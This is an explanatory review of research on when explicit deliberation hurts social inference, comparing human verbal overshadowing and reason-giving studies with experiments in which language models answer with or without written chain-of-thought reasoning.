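# When Explicit Deliberation Hurts Performance in Social Inference Tasks

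## Deliberation, intuition and what "hurts" means

Social inference is figuring out what another person or agent believes, wants, feels, means or will do. People can do this by intuition, reaching a judgment with no explicit intermediate steps, or by deliberation, going through the case step by step first, usually in words. Psychologists have compared the two in people for decades. Researchers can now run a similar comparison on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because a model can either answer at once or first write out some reasoning, usually called a chain of thought.

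Written reasoning helps a great deal in mathematics and programming. In *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025), a version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 83.8% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, when it reasoned first, and 68.6% when it did not. Reasoning helps less reliably with questions about other minds. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), Gong, Li and colleagues asked the small open model Qwen3-8B what the speakers in a set of conversations believed, wanted or felt. Turning reasoning on lowered its accuracy from 70.5% to 64.8%, but raised it by about five points on another test of the same general kind. An explanation therefore has to cover both why reasoning can lower such scores and why it does so only sometimes.

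The contrast between intuition and deliberation comes from the dual-process view in psychology. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, defend a version in which fast autonomous processes (Type 1) supply a default response, and slower reflective ones (Type 2) sometimes step in and replace it. Looser versions also describe Type 1 as unconscious, effortless and associative, and Type 2 as conscious, rule-based and tied to language. Six such either-or features could combine in 64 ways, as *Dual Process Theory* (2022) points out, but these versions allow only two. The main rival view holds that intuition and deliberation differ only in degree. De Neys (2021), in *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking*, argued that no good evidence decides between the two views and that psychologists would gain nothing from deciding. Dewey (2021) replied, in *Reframing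 Single- and Dual-Process Theories as Cognitive Models*, that this is true only of the way the two camps have traditionally framed their dispute. A 2026 review, *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology*, still treated the dispute as open. Experiments on social inference mostly don't need it resolved, because they compare more deliberation with less, and both views allow for that.

### How a model answers, with and without reasoning

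A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) describes how the input passes once, in one direction, through the network's layers to produce a probability for every possible next token. In a direct answer, the first tokens are the answer, so the model has had no chance to revisit an assumption. If the model writes out its reasoning first, that text can serve as a notepad, because the model processes everything so far, including its own output, before producing each new token. The paper likens direct answers to fast human thinking and written reasoning to slow human thinking, but warns that AI typically works in fundamentally different ways from human cognition. A model's direct answer is "intuitive" only in the sense that no written steps come before it.

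Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, put the difference in symbols. Let *x* be the question and *y* the answer. A direct answer is a draw from the model's distribution given the question alone, *y* ~ LM(· | *x*). For a reasoned answer, the user adds an instruction *δ*, such as "think step by step", and the model writes some reasoning *c* before it answers:

*c* ~ LM(· | *x*, *δ*), then *y* ~ LM(· | *x*, *δ*, *c*).

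An experiment that compares a bare question with "think step by step" changes both the instruction and the text the model writes before answering. Sin and colleagues separated the two by telling models to state the answer first and justify it afterwards, so the answer had no written reasoning to draw on. Accuracy was still higher than with plain direct answering in about 85% of 117 pairings of model and test. The wording of a request can evidently shift answers by itself, so the original comparison measures both effects together.

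Reasoning that a user asks for also differs from reasoning that developers have trained into a model. In an early example of the first kind, Hagendorff and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 arithmetic puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one puzzle, a colony of bats doubles daily and fills a cave in 60 days, and the model must say when the cave was half full. The tempting answer is day 30, but the correct answer is day 59. Adding "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" raised correct answers from 5% to 28% and cut the tempting error from 80% to 29%. Other errors rose from 15% to 43% because most of the algebra was flawed.

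Developers usually train reasoning models first on examples of reasoning, then with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its final answer passes an automatic check, according to a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). The resulting models plan, verify and backtrack at length. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports results for both prompted and trained reasoning on one task, predicting which research ideas will succeed. An instruction to reason step by step lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy from 30.0% to 27.4%, while the thinking variant of Qwen3 beat the standard one by about five points.

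A thinking budget controls how much of this text the model writes before answering. Some companies offer an effort setting (low, medium, high) that influences the length without fixing it. With an open model, researchers can impose a hard cap. Gong and colleagues stopped the reasoning at a chosen number of tokens and inserted the marker that ends it, which forces an answer. A larger budget may not improve the answer proportionally. On the research-forecasting task, GPT-5 improved with each increase in effort, but by less each time.

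### A false-belief story

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and to predict behaviour from them. The classic test is a short story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to a box. The question is where Sally thinks the marble is. The correct answer is the basket, and reaching it requires keeping what Sally knows apart from what one knows oneself. This is a first-order question because it concerns a single mental state.

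Now suppose that Sally watched the move through a window and Anne never noticed. Sally thinks the marble is in the box, but Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is still in the basket. A question about what Anne thinks Sally thinks is a second-order question because it puts one belief inside another, and more levels can be added. HiToM, one of the tests that Gong and colleagues used, has questions from order zero (where the object really is) to order four, and some of its characters deceive one another.

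Following a Sally-Anne story is mostly a matter of keeping track of who was in the room, who saw what, and who saw whom seeing it, so it would not be surprising if writing things down helped. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) compares models with and without reasoning on these stories and concludes that reasoning makes them more robust. Deciding whether a stranger's smile is friendly is also a social inference, but it involves little to keep track of.

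### Four things "hurts" can mean

"Hurts" most often means lower accuracy against an answer key. In the first version of the story, Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, so a model that reasons and then answers "the box" is wrong.

But answer keys sometimes accept only one reading when the story allows others. In one item from ToMBench, another test in the study by Gong and colleagues, two girls watch other children on a playground, and the question is why Xiao Hong smiles at Xiao Fang. A model that had to reason before it saw the answer options inferred that the smile signals an agreement to go to the park. The options included a remembered joke and a wish to make new friends together, but nothing about an agreement, and the model lost the point. The story permits the model's reading, so counting the lost point against deliberation would overstate the harm.

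In a game, performance is measured by payoff rather than against an answer key. Suppose one player proposes how to split ten dollars and the other accepts or refuses, with a refusal leaving both with nothing. A proposer who reasons that the other player will prefer one dollar to none, and so offers one dollar, may well be refused and earn less than an unthinking offer of half would have.

The last meaning of "hurts" is that the model matches human behaviour less closely, which matters to anyone who uses models in place of people in surveys or experiments. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) compared GPT-4's social judgments about robots with people's. The prompt "Let's think step by step" often failed to make GPT-4 reason before giving a score. A firmer instruction did make it reason, but the correlation with people's judgments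 was then 0.15 lower than with no reasoning.

The same change can improve results on one of these measures and worsen them on another. On the trick puzzles of Hagendorff and colleagues, people got 38% right, while ChatGPT-4, which usually reasoned in writing, got 96%. The model was very accurate, but its answers were a poor match for people's.

### Which comparisons can show harm

The strongest evidence comes from one model, with the same weights (the numbers set by training), answering the same questions with reasoning on and off. Several recent models allow this; *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) lists Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and Qwen3 32B. Experiments on people make a similar comparison by telling a randomly chosen half of the participants to think carefully and the other half to go with their first impression.

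Two different models make a much weaker comparison, since they differ in far more than reasoning. The best illustration is a correction that Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* They had AI judges rate emotional-support chats on a ten-point scale for restraint in giving advice, that is, for listening when the user wants a listener. Three reasoning models scored about two points below non-reasoning relatives:

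| Comparison | Difference in restraint score |
|---|---|
| o3 against GPT-5.4 | −2.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.92 |
| GLM-Z1-9B against GLM-4-9B | −2.74 |
| Reasoning on against off, same weights, 11 models pooled | +0.17 (95% interval −0.17 to +0.57) |

Huang and colleagues first interpreted the gaps in the first three rows as evidence that reasoning hurt performance. They withdrew that claim after running the test in the last row, where none of the 11 models did significantly worse with reasoning on and three did significantly better. Because the test used only 24 to 27 scenarios per model and relied on language models as judges, it could have missed a small effect, but it would have detected a two-point loss across all the models.

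A correlation between long reasoning and wrong answers is even weaker evidence. Gong and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster among its longest responses. But these long, wrong responses were mostly to the higher-order questions, and hard questions will produce both long responses and errors even if the length does no harm. Length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, as Hu and colleagues cite evidence that it often tracks how closely a problem resembles the training data.

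Some of DeepSeek-R1's errors may also be responses that the output limit cut off, if that limit covered the reasoning as well as the answer. Gong and colleagues set the limit at 2,048 tokens wherever this was possible. That is about 8,200 characters at the usual four or so per token, and DeepSeek-R1's errors cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters. Gong and colleagues also varied the budget on fixed questions, which is a better test than a correlation. But a cap that forces an early answer can raise scores just because the model answers before it reaches the output limit.

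Switching a model's reasoning on and off while changing nothing else can reveal harm even on tasks that aren't social. *SyntaxBench* (2026) has models carry out simple operations on strings of letters. Qwen3.6-27B did worse at recognising palindromes with reasoning on, while for Gemma4-31B the setting made practically no difference. So if reasoning lowers a model's score on questions about minds, that alone doesn't show that the drop is specific to social inference.

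### Where written reasoning pays

The broadest survey of the gains is by Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?* They went through 4,642 papers from three conferences, found 110 that compared step-by-step prompts with direct answers, and collected 1,218 comparisons. Step-by-step prompts added 14.2 points on average in symbolic tasks, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. Everywhere else the average went from 56.1 to 56.8. They then ran their own tests, with 14 models and 20 datasets:

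| Type of task | Direct answer (%) | Step by step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6 | 50.2 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 |

On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, as much as 95% of the gain from written reasoning came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Sprague and colleagues conclude that written reasoning mainly helps a model carry out and keep track of symbolic steps, and that it does this less well than an ordinary solver program.

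Two of their datasets bear on social inference, and the results differ. SiQA contains questions about everyday social situations, such as why someone did something or how someone will feel afterwards. With step-by-step prompts, nine of the 14 models did worse, four did better and one stayed level, and the average fell from 68.2% to 66.9%. In the object-placement stories from a dataset called MuSR, the model must say where a character will look for a thing that may have moved, as in a longer version of the story of Sally and her marble. On these, 12 of the 14 models improved, and GPT-4o went from 45.3% to 67.6%. Both datasets are about other people, but only the MuSR stories have much to keep track of.

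These results all concern prompted reasoning in 2024 models. Later evidence on it is, if anything, less favorable. In *Prompting Science Report 2*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that it gave non-reasoning models small average gains, but also made their answers more variable and sometimes caused errors on questions they would otherwise get right. Trained reasoning helps more, and its benefits extend well beyond mathematics. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compared four models with and without thinking on two sets of factual questions, and accuracy was higher with thinking in all eight comparisons. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-5 rose from 20.1% to 41.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 2.9 points there and gave more false answers than it did without thinking.

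On a task closer to social inference, *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) found that thinking helped models label the emotions in short texts in 12 of 14 comparisons. On simpler sentiment tasks, such as telling a good review from a bad one, it hurt performance in 36% to 57% of comparisons. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found a similar pattern in logic puzzles, where models without reasoning matched or beat their reasoning counterparts on the easy puzzles and fell behind on those of medium difficulty. Perhaps the effect of reasoning depends on how much work a question takes, whether or not it concerns a mind. Gong and colleagues' results on belief questions fit that idea poorly, since extra reasoning seemed to do the most damage on the hardest test.

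## Verbal overshadowing in people and in models

Long before anyone asked a language model to think step by step, psychologists knew that people who describe a face they have seen are often worse at recognising it afterwards, an effect called verbal overshadowing. Recognising a face isn't quite social inference, because it means identifying someone, not working out what they think or want. But verbal overshadowing is probably the best-tested example of a judgment getting worse when people put something into words, and researchers have since used it as a guide to where written reasoning might harm models.

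### The bank robber

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, showed people a short video of a staged bank robbery. After 20 minutes on an unrelated task, half of the participants spent five minutes writing down everything they could remember about the robber's face, while the other half listed US states and their capitals. Everyone then had to pick the robber from a line-up of eight similar faces or say he was not there. Of those who had listed capitals, 64% picked the robber, compared with 39% of those who had described his face.

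With only 44 people in each group, the 95% interval around that 25-point gap runs from 5 to 45 points, and later studies tended to find smaller effects or none. Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014) therefore repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories for *Registered Replication Report*, using the original video and line-up and a protocol that Schooler helped to write. By mistake, the protocol put the description straight after the video and the 20-minute task (a crossword) after that. This order resembled another of the 1990 experiments, in which describing the robber had lowered accuracy by 22 points. After one lab noticed the error, 22 labs reran the experiment in the intended order.

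| When people described the robber | Labs | People | Change in correct identifications | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the video | 31 | 3,727 | −4.0 points | −7.2 to −0.9 |
| 20 minutes later, just before the line-up | 22 | 2,055 | −16.3 points | −20.5 to −12.1 |

In the intended order, all 22 labs found a loss, ranging from 1 to 29 points. In the other order, the labs' results ranged from an 18-point loss to a 14-point gain. No single lab could rule out zero effect in that order, so the small loss is visible only in the pooled data.

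So the effect is real, but its size depends heavily on timing. The reason is less clear, because moving the description changes both the delay between seeing the robber and describing him and the delay between describing him and seeing the line-up. Alogna and colleagues point out that it matters to the police which delay is responsible. Witnesses rarely describe a criminal immediately after the crime, so most are at risk if a delay before the description is enough to cause harm. Few are at risk if the harm occurs only when the line-up comes straight after the description, because that rarely happens.

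### Three accounts of the harm

Chin and Schooler (2008), in *Why do words hurt?*, review three explanations. The original one was that the description replaces the memory, or at least competes with it. Someone who has written "thin lips, brown hair" later compares the photographs with those words, and the words fit several photographs. The description probably doesn't replace the memory outright, because giving people less time to choose reduced the harm in one of the 1990 experiments. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino take this as evidence that the visual memory survives and comes to mind before the verbal one.

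If the words themselves cause the harm, poor descriptions should cause more of it than good ones, and some evidence supports this. Meissner, Brigham and Kelley varied how freely people could guess while describing a face, and the harm was greatest when people had to fill 25 lines even if they were guessing. A study of wine tasting, which Chin and Schooler also review, found that describing a wine impaired recognition only in regular drinkers without training. Trained experts had the vocabulary for what they tasted, and people who didn't drink wine had noticed little that words could distort. But many studies have found no link between the quality of a description and later accuracy. *Verbal overshadowing of face memory does occur in children too!* found none in children or adults.

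The harm also spreads beyond the thing described, which contradicts the replacement account. In one series of experiments, people saw 13 faces and described only the last, yet they became worse at recognising the other 12 as well. In another, describing a car impaired memory for a face.

Those results are easier to explain if describing something changes how people look at whatever comes next. People recognise a face largely as a whole, but they have to describe it part by part. On this processing account, the part-by-part habit carries over into the line-up. A task that induces the habit without any description should then also impair recognition, and Macrae and Lewis found one that does. They showed people the robbery video, followed by large letters made up of small letters. People who reported the small letters were worse at picking out the robber than a control group, and people who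 reported the large ones were better. The habit should also wear off, and listening to music or working on a maze after the description removes the impairment. This might be why so little of the effect remained after a 20-minute crossword in the replication. *Verbalization produces a transfer inappropriate processing shift* (2002) uses the same idea to explain why the effect appears in so many tasks yet disappears so easily. The account's weak point is that the shift itself was mostly inferred. Chin and Schooler noted in 2008 that surprisingly little research had tried to measure it directly.

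The remaining possibility is that describing a face doesn't affect the memory but makes witnesses more reluctant to choose anyone. If the robber is in the line-up, a cautious witness's answer of "not present" is wrong. But caution should improve accuracy when the robber is absent and make no difference when witnesses have to pick someone. Clare and Lewandowsky found both patterns in 2004. However, at least two other studies had found that describing the face reduced accuracy even when witnesses had to pick.

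Alogna and colleagues published counts for each lab that separate wrong picks from "not present" responses, which allows a further check. Added up across labs, they come to:

| Group | Picked the robber | Picked a wrong face | Said "not present" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described him straight away | 51% | 22% | 27% |
| Control group | 55% | 26% | 19% |
| Described him after 20 minutes | 38% | 25% | 37% |
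| Control group | 54% | 25% | 21% |

A witness who only becomes more cautious should make fewer right picks and fewer wrong ones, and wrong picks should probably fall more because they tend to be less certain. When people described the robber straight away, right and wrong picks both fell by four points, which is roughly what caution alone would produce. When they described him after 20 minutes, right picks fell by 16 points and wrong picks didn't fall. Caution alone can't easily produce that, so these witnesses had probably also become worse at telling the robber from the other faces.

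A better test uses some line-ups without the culprit, so that researchers can estimate caution and memory separately. Wilson and colleagues ran both versions of the robbery experiment this way. According to *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* (Holdstock, Dalton and colleagues, 2022), an immediate description did not reduce witnesses' ability to tell guilty from innocent faces, but a delayed one did. The delayed descriptions also contained fewer of the features that set the robber apart. Holdstock and colleagues then ran the delayed version with a new video and 2,000 people. Describing the culprit still led to fewer correct identifications, but this time because people were more cautious, with no detectable change in their ability to tell the faces apart.

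Caution therefore explains at least part of the effect, but researchers haven't settled how much harm to recognition remains after controlling for it. This matters for wider claims about deliberation, because a witness who has only become more reluctant to choose hasn't lost any ability to judge.

Verbal overshadowing also has fairly clear limits. Researchers have found it for colours, voices, music and wines, which are hard to describe precisely. It does not extend to things that are easy to put into words, such as a spoken statement. Thinking aloud makes people worse at insight problems, where the solution tends to come suddenly, but not at analytic problems, which they can work through in steps. Describing faces of another race, which people tend to process feature by feature anyway, did no harm in the study that tested it. *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy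 relationship* notes that describing a face sometimes helps people recognise it.

### Six tasks for language models

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, asked whether the tasks on which verbal thinking harms people are also the ones on which written reasoning harms models. They sorted the psychological literature into six kinds of task, chose one experiment to represent each kind, and built a much larger version of it for models. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, took all six:

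| Task | Measure | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar | Accuracy | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Matching faces | Accuracy | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Categories with exceptions | Rounds needed to learn | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Spotting a contradiction | Accuracy, largest of three sets | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Tilting cups | Accuracy | 38% | 40% |
| Choosing an apartment | Accuracy, hardest and easiest sets | 47% and 80% | 45% and 87% |

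An artificial grammar is a small network of points joined by lettered arrows. Following the arrows from start to finish spells out a valid string. People who see enough valid strings can tell new ones from invalid ones without being able to say how, and telling them to put the rules into words sometimes makes them worse at this. Liu and colleagues generated 100 such grammars, showed the models 15 valid strings from each, and asked whether a new string followed the same rules. Half of the 4,400 new strings had one letter changed, so guessing would score 50%.

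Written reasoning lowered accuracy by 23.1 percentage points in GPT-4o, 8.8 in Llama 3.1 70B, 8.0 in Claude 3 Opus and 6.1 in Gemini 1.5 Pro. Three other Llama models lost about two points each, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant change. The most quoted gap is larger, but it compares two different models. On a subset of 440 strings, the reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%, against 94.0% for GPT-4o answering directly. GPT-4o itself fell to 62.5% when it reasoned step by step on a subset of the same size, so most of the gap also appears within a single model.

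In one printed response, GPT-4o wrote that all the example strings had seven letters, although about half had five or six. It then rejected a valid string for having six. Liu and colleagues told the model to look at pairs of neighbouring letters, a good strategy for these grammars, but accuracy reached only 68.4%. Explicit deliberation still hurt performance on somewhat simpler grammars, but not on the simplest ones, where GPT-4o scored 100% with or without it.

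The face task adapted the robbery experiment for models that accept images. Each of its 500 problems showed one computer-generated face and then five candidates, all matching the same verbal description, and the model had to find the same person. All six models scored lower with written reasoning, five of them significantly. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 66.0% to 54.6% and Claude 3 Opus from 44.0% to 29.6%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell only from 97.8% to 94.8%. Two models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, often because they answered that all the images showed the same person, so their small losses are weak evidence that reasoning hurts.

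Unlike the human participants, the models had the first face available throughout, so there was no memory for a description to replace. The main test also had no "not present" option, which rules out the kind of caution that explains part of the human effect. Of the three accounts of the human effect, that leaves something like the processing shift, or a version of replacement in which the model relies on its own text instead of the image.

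A follow-up test fits less well with the idea that words are too coarse for faces. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 sets in which the five candidates had different descriptions, so a correct description should have been enough to find the right one. Accuracy still fell, from 61% to 32%. This supports their claim that the effect generalises, but the loss was more than twice as large as in the main test. If verbal overshadowing were the explanation, we would expect a smaller loss when words can separate the faces.

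In the third task, the model had to learn which of two classes each of ten vehicles belonged to, with feedback after every guess. One feature, such as driving on glaciers or in jungles, indicated the right class for eight vehicles and the wrong class for the other two. Each vehicle also had a unique licence plate, so a learner could classify all ten correctly by remembering the plates. People who are asked to explain such categories tend to look for a general rule and learn more slowly. The models also learned more slowly when they reasoned. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed 6.4 rounds with reasoning and 2.3 without, and Claude 3 Opus needed 5.5 and 2.4. With reasoning, GPT-4o often failed to finish within the limit of 15 rounds, and its accuracy levelled off at eight out of ten, which is what following the general rule would give. On the first round, when it had nothing to remember yet, it did better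 with reasoning than without.

Unlike the grammar loss, this one was easy to repair. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore the other features and check whether it had seen the licence plate before, it learned the whole list by the second round, with or without written reasoning. The model could evidently still use the plates while reasoning, but reasoning had led it to a plausible but wrong strategy.

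### Where the parallel failed

People also do worse on the other three tasks when they think in words, but the models showed no consistent harm. One task was to judge whether two statements could both be true, such as "if A then always B" and "A, but not B". People who first try to explain how both could hold get worse at noticing the contradiction. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B improved by 16 to 43 points, depending on the set of statements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed, and Claude 3 Opus lost 3 to 8 points. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost about 5 points on two of the sets and gained one point on the third.

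The cup task shows two glasses of different shapes, one containing water. The question is how much water the empty one needs so that both start to spill at the same angle. People do better when they imagine tilting the glasses than when they reason about them. Models scored between 31% and 42% in either condition, with no significant differences. But the test had only 100 problems, so this is weak evidence of no effect. It was too small to show whether one model's drop from 39% to 31% was more than chance.

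In the last task, the model chose the best of four apartments after reading 80 statements about each. People do badly when they deliberate over many features they saw only briefly, and in the original study they chose better after a distracting task than after deliberating. Written reasoning improved both Claude models' scores at every level of difficulty, by up to 15 points. Llama 3.1 70B's score fell from 42% to 6% on the hardest sets, but mainly because it often failed to return an answer after reasoning, so the drop is weak evidence of worse judgment.

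Liu and colleagues explain the split by whether models share the limitation that causes the human failure. Language captures fine visual differences and complicated letter patterns poorly, and it draws both people and models towards simple general rules. That would account for the results on faces, grammars and vehicles. In the other tasks, either the limitation or the useful ability is specific to people. Untrained people know little formal logic, but models have seen a great deal of it. Models can reread all the apartment statements, while people have to rely on memory. In the cup task, people benefit from imagining the movement, but a model that has never handled a glass probably has no such ability for written reasoning to disrupt.

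This explanation is sensible, and Liu and colleagues had reasons from the human literature to expect less harm in the last three tasks. But it rests on one experiment of each kind, and they had to change every experiment to suit models. They concede that these changes might explain why some of the human effects didn't appear. For instance, an agent with limited memory might choose apartments as badly as people do.

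They also tested whether human failures predict harm better than chance. They compared their 50 differences between direct and step-by-step scores with 378 from the survey by Sprague and colleagues. In 100,000 random samples of 50 from that survey, none had as large an average loss. This is good evidence that these tasks are unusually bad for written reasoning, but weaker evidence that searching the psychological literature will reliably find such tasks, because the 50 differences came from just six tasks and so are far from independent.

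None of the six tasks involves inferring what someone believes, wants or means. The closest is face matching, which involves only recognizing identity. Later sections discuss judgments of character and feeling, and whether a mismatch between words and the thing being judged can explain failures on social tasks.

### Newer models

Liu and colleagues tested only models from 2024 or earlier, and current models are far more capable. Even among the older models, the strongest on the face task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lost only three points. However, its starting score of 97.8% was so close to perfect that the test may have been too easy to show much.

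The closest recent evidence is Zhang's (2026) *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, which tested 15 open models and six leading closed ones on spatial questions about images, such as which of two overlapping shapes is in front. Short written reasoning often made the open models worse, and Zhang traced the harm to what the models had written. When neutral filler text of the same length replaced the reasoning, accuracy stayed within about two points of direct answering. Showing the image again after the reasoning recovered less than one point.

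Zhang tested whether models still use an image after writing out their reasoning, using pairs of pictures that were identical except for which shape was in front. After a model wrote its reasoning about one picture, Zhang removed the concluding sentence and swapped in the other picture. A model that still used the image should then have changed its answer. On a scale where 100 means that the answer always follows the image and 0 means that it never does, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 62 when answering directly and 8 when continuing from its own reasoning. A larger, 32-billion-parameter model from the same family had the same problem, so size alone doesn't fix it. Models got about 3,000 questions right when answering directly but wrong after reasoning. In 57% of these cases, the reasoning ended with a false statement about the picture. In another 24%, the model described the picture correctly but chose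 the wrong option.

This looks much like the replacement account of verbal overshadowing, even though the image was available the whole time. Once the model has written a description, that description determines its answer. Reasoning then helps if the description is more accurate than the model's direct answer would have been, and hurts if it is less accurate. Two papers provide related evidence. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) found that as models reason, they less and less often reconsider what they see, while they check the reasoning itself more often until about halfway through. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) found that models can accurately draw some things they cannot describe in words, so a written description can leave out information that the model has.

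Writing a description first did not hurt the six leading closed models, which described the pictures about as accurately as they answered questions about them. When the picture changed after they had written a correct description, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini-4-Argon answered from the new picture. The other three, which Zhang ran with their built-in reasoning switched off, answered from their text, as the open models had. Zhang's questions concern shapes and positions, so they don't show whether a current model would still do worse on the faces or the letter strings. The results suggest that a model can write a description without being bound by it, at least when it can look at the picture again before answering.

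## Judging people by first impression or by careful thought

Judging whether a stranger is kind, competent or upset is a lot like recognising a face. Much of the evidence is visual, people take it in all at once, and they find it hard to put into words. If describing a robber makes witnesses worse at picking him out, thinking carefully about a stranger might also make people worse at judging that stranger.

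Most people seem to expect intuition to work better than deliberation for reading other people's feelings. Ma-Kellams and Lerner (2016), in *Trust Your Gut or Think Carefully*, asked 100 people how they would coach an employee to get better at inferring others' feelings, and 74 recommended intuitive over analytical thinking. When the goal was to make the employee worse at it, 84 of 106 people chose analytical thinking. The experiments support this belief much less than its popularity suggests.

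### Judgments from a few seconds

Psychologists call a short excerpt of someone's behaviour a thin slice. *A Thin Slice Perspective on the Accuracy of First Impressions* applies the term to judgments of passing states, such as moods, as well as lasting traits. Earlier researchers had used clips of about five minutes, but Ambady and Rosenthal (1993), in *Half a Minute*, showed strangers silent clips of college teachers that lasted less than 30 seconds. The strangers rated each teacher on 15 characteristics, such as how accepting, optimistic or professional the teacher seemed. Ambady and Rosenthal then compared these ratings with the teachers' end-of-semester evaluations from their own students. According to Harvard Magazine's *Snap Judgments Work* (2001), the correlation was 0.76, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Ratings of clips lasting five or even two seconds still predicted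 the evaluations. In a second study, similar ratings of high-school teachers predicted what their principal thought of them.

This result is impressive but easy to overstate. The college study covered only 13 teachers, so the 95% interval around that correlation runs from roughly 0.36 to 0.92. Ambady and Rosenthal also averaged the ratings of several viewers, which cancels out much of each viewer's error, so one person watching one clip would probably do worse. Student evaluations also partly measure how much students like a teacher, so strangers and students may agree because both respond to the same warm manner, whether or not the teacher teaches well. Simply Psychology's *Thin-Slicing Judgments In Psychology* points out more generally that some snap judgments reflect a shared cultural bias, in which case people agree but are still wrong.

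Thin-slice studies also show only that a quick judgment can be fairly good, not whether a slower one would be better. In *The Underlying Cognitive Processes of Thin Slices Judgments on Teaching Quality*, Vinokic, Begrich and colleagues (2025) asked people to describe how they had arrived at their ratings of classroom videos. People who watched 30 seconds relied mostly on associations and tended to stick with their initial impression. Those who watched 10 minutes also used more analytical thinking, which sometimes changed their initial judgment. But the study was exploratory and concerned how people form these impressions, so it doesn't show whether the changes were improvements.

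### Giving reasons

To test whether thinking hurts judgment, researchers often make some people think more by asking them for reasons. In an experiment by Wilson and Schooler (1991), students rated several jams, and half of them first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The other half, the control group, wrote about their choice of university major. *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, in the MIT Press Reader, reports that the control group's ratings correlated 0.55 with those of trained experts, compared with only 0.11 for the students who gave reasons for their taste in jam. The students who gave reasons may have written down whatever was easy to say about a jam and then adjusted their ratings to fit.

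Ambady applied the same idea to thin slices. She told Harvard Magazine that people judge less accurately if they write down their reasons first. In *The Perils of Pondering* (2010), she compared the effects of giving reasons and of doing a demanding mental task while judging. Giving reasons made people's ratings of teachers less accurate, but the mental task did not. This is what we would expect if such impressions take little conscious effort and deliberation mostly interferes with them.

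*On Being Sad and Mistaken* (Ambady and Gray, 2002) offers indirect support. It found that people who had been made sad were worse at judging teachers from thin slices of behaviour and at judging what kind of relationship two people had. Ambady and Gray favoured the explanation that sadness makes people deliberate more. But sadness also changes many other things, including how much people care about the task, so the experiments that asked people for reasons are better evidence.

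Even those experiments test the effect of having to give reasons, which is narrower than careful thought. People who have to give reasons must think of things that are easy to state, and they may then feel bound by what they said. Someone could think hard about a teacher for a minute without putting reasons into words or feeling bound by them.

### Careful thought and other people's feelings

Ma-Kellams and Lerner found the opposite of Ambady's result. In their main experiment, 74 senior professionals taking executive courses at Harvard wrote eight to ten sentences about a time when either intuition or careful reasoning had served them well. They then paired up for a three-minute mock job interview. Afterwards everyone rated how strongly they had felt each of 20 moods, such as nervous or proud, and how strongly they thought their partner had felt them. The guesses of people who had written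 about careful reasoning correlated 0.76 on average with their partner's own ratings, compared with 0.66 for those who had written about intuition.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so a few different participants could have made the result non-significant. The manipulation was also indirect. Writing about a past success might put someone in a reflective mood, but it doesn't ensure that they deliberate about the person in front of them. Independent coders found more complex thinking in the essays about reasoning, but participants wrote those essays before the interview, so this doesn't show whether they deliberated during it.

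Ma-Kellams and Lerner also ran two correlational studies using the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short trick problems much like the one about bats in a cave that Hagendorff and colleagues gave to GPT-3. Among 72 executives, those who scored higher on the test were also better at reading their interview partner. In a separate group of 449 people, higher scorers were better at naming emotions from photographs of eyes. The difference was small. People who solved all three problems averaged 26.4 correct answers out of 36, and people who solved none averaged 24.9. The difference remained after controlling for gender and intelligence, but people who check their maths may also differ from others in how hard they try. The "correct" answers in the eyes test are the ones most observers agreed on, so the test measures agreement with other people's impressions.

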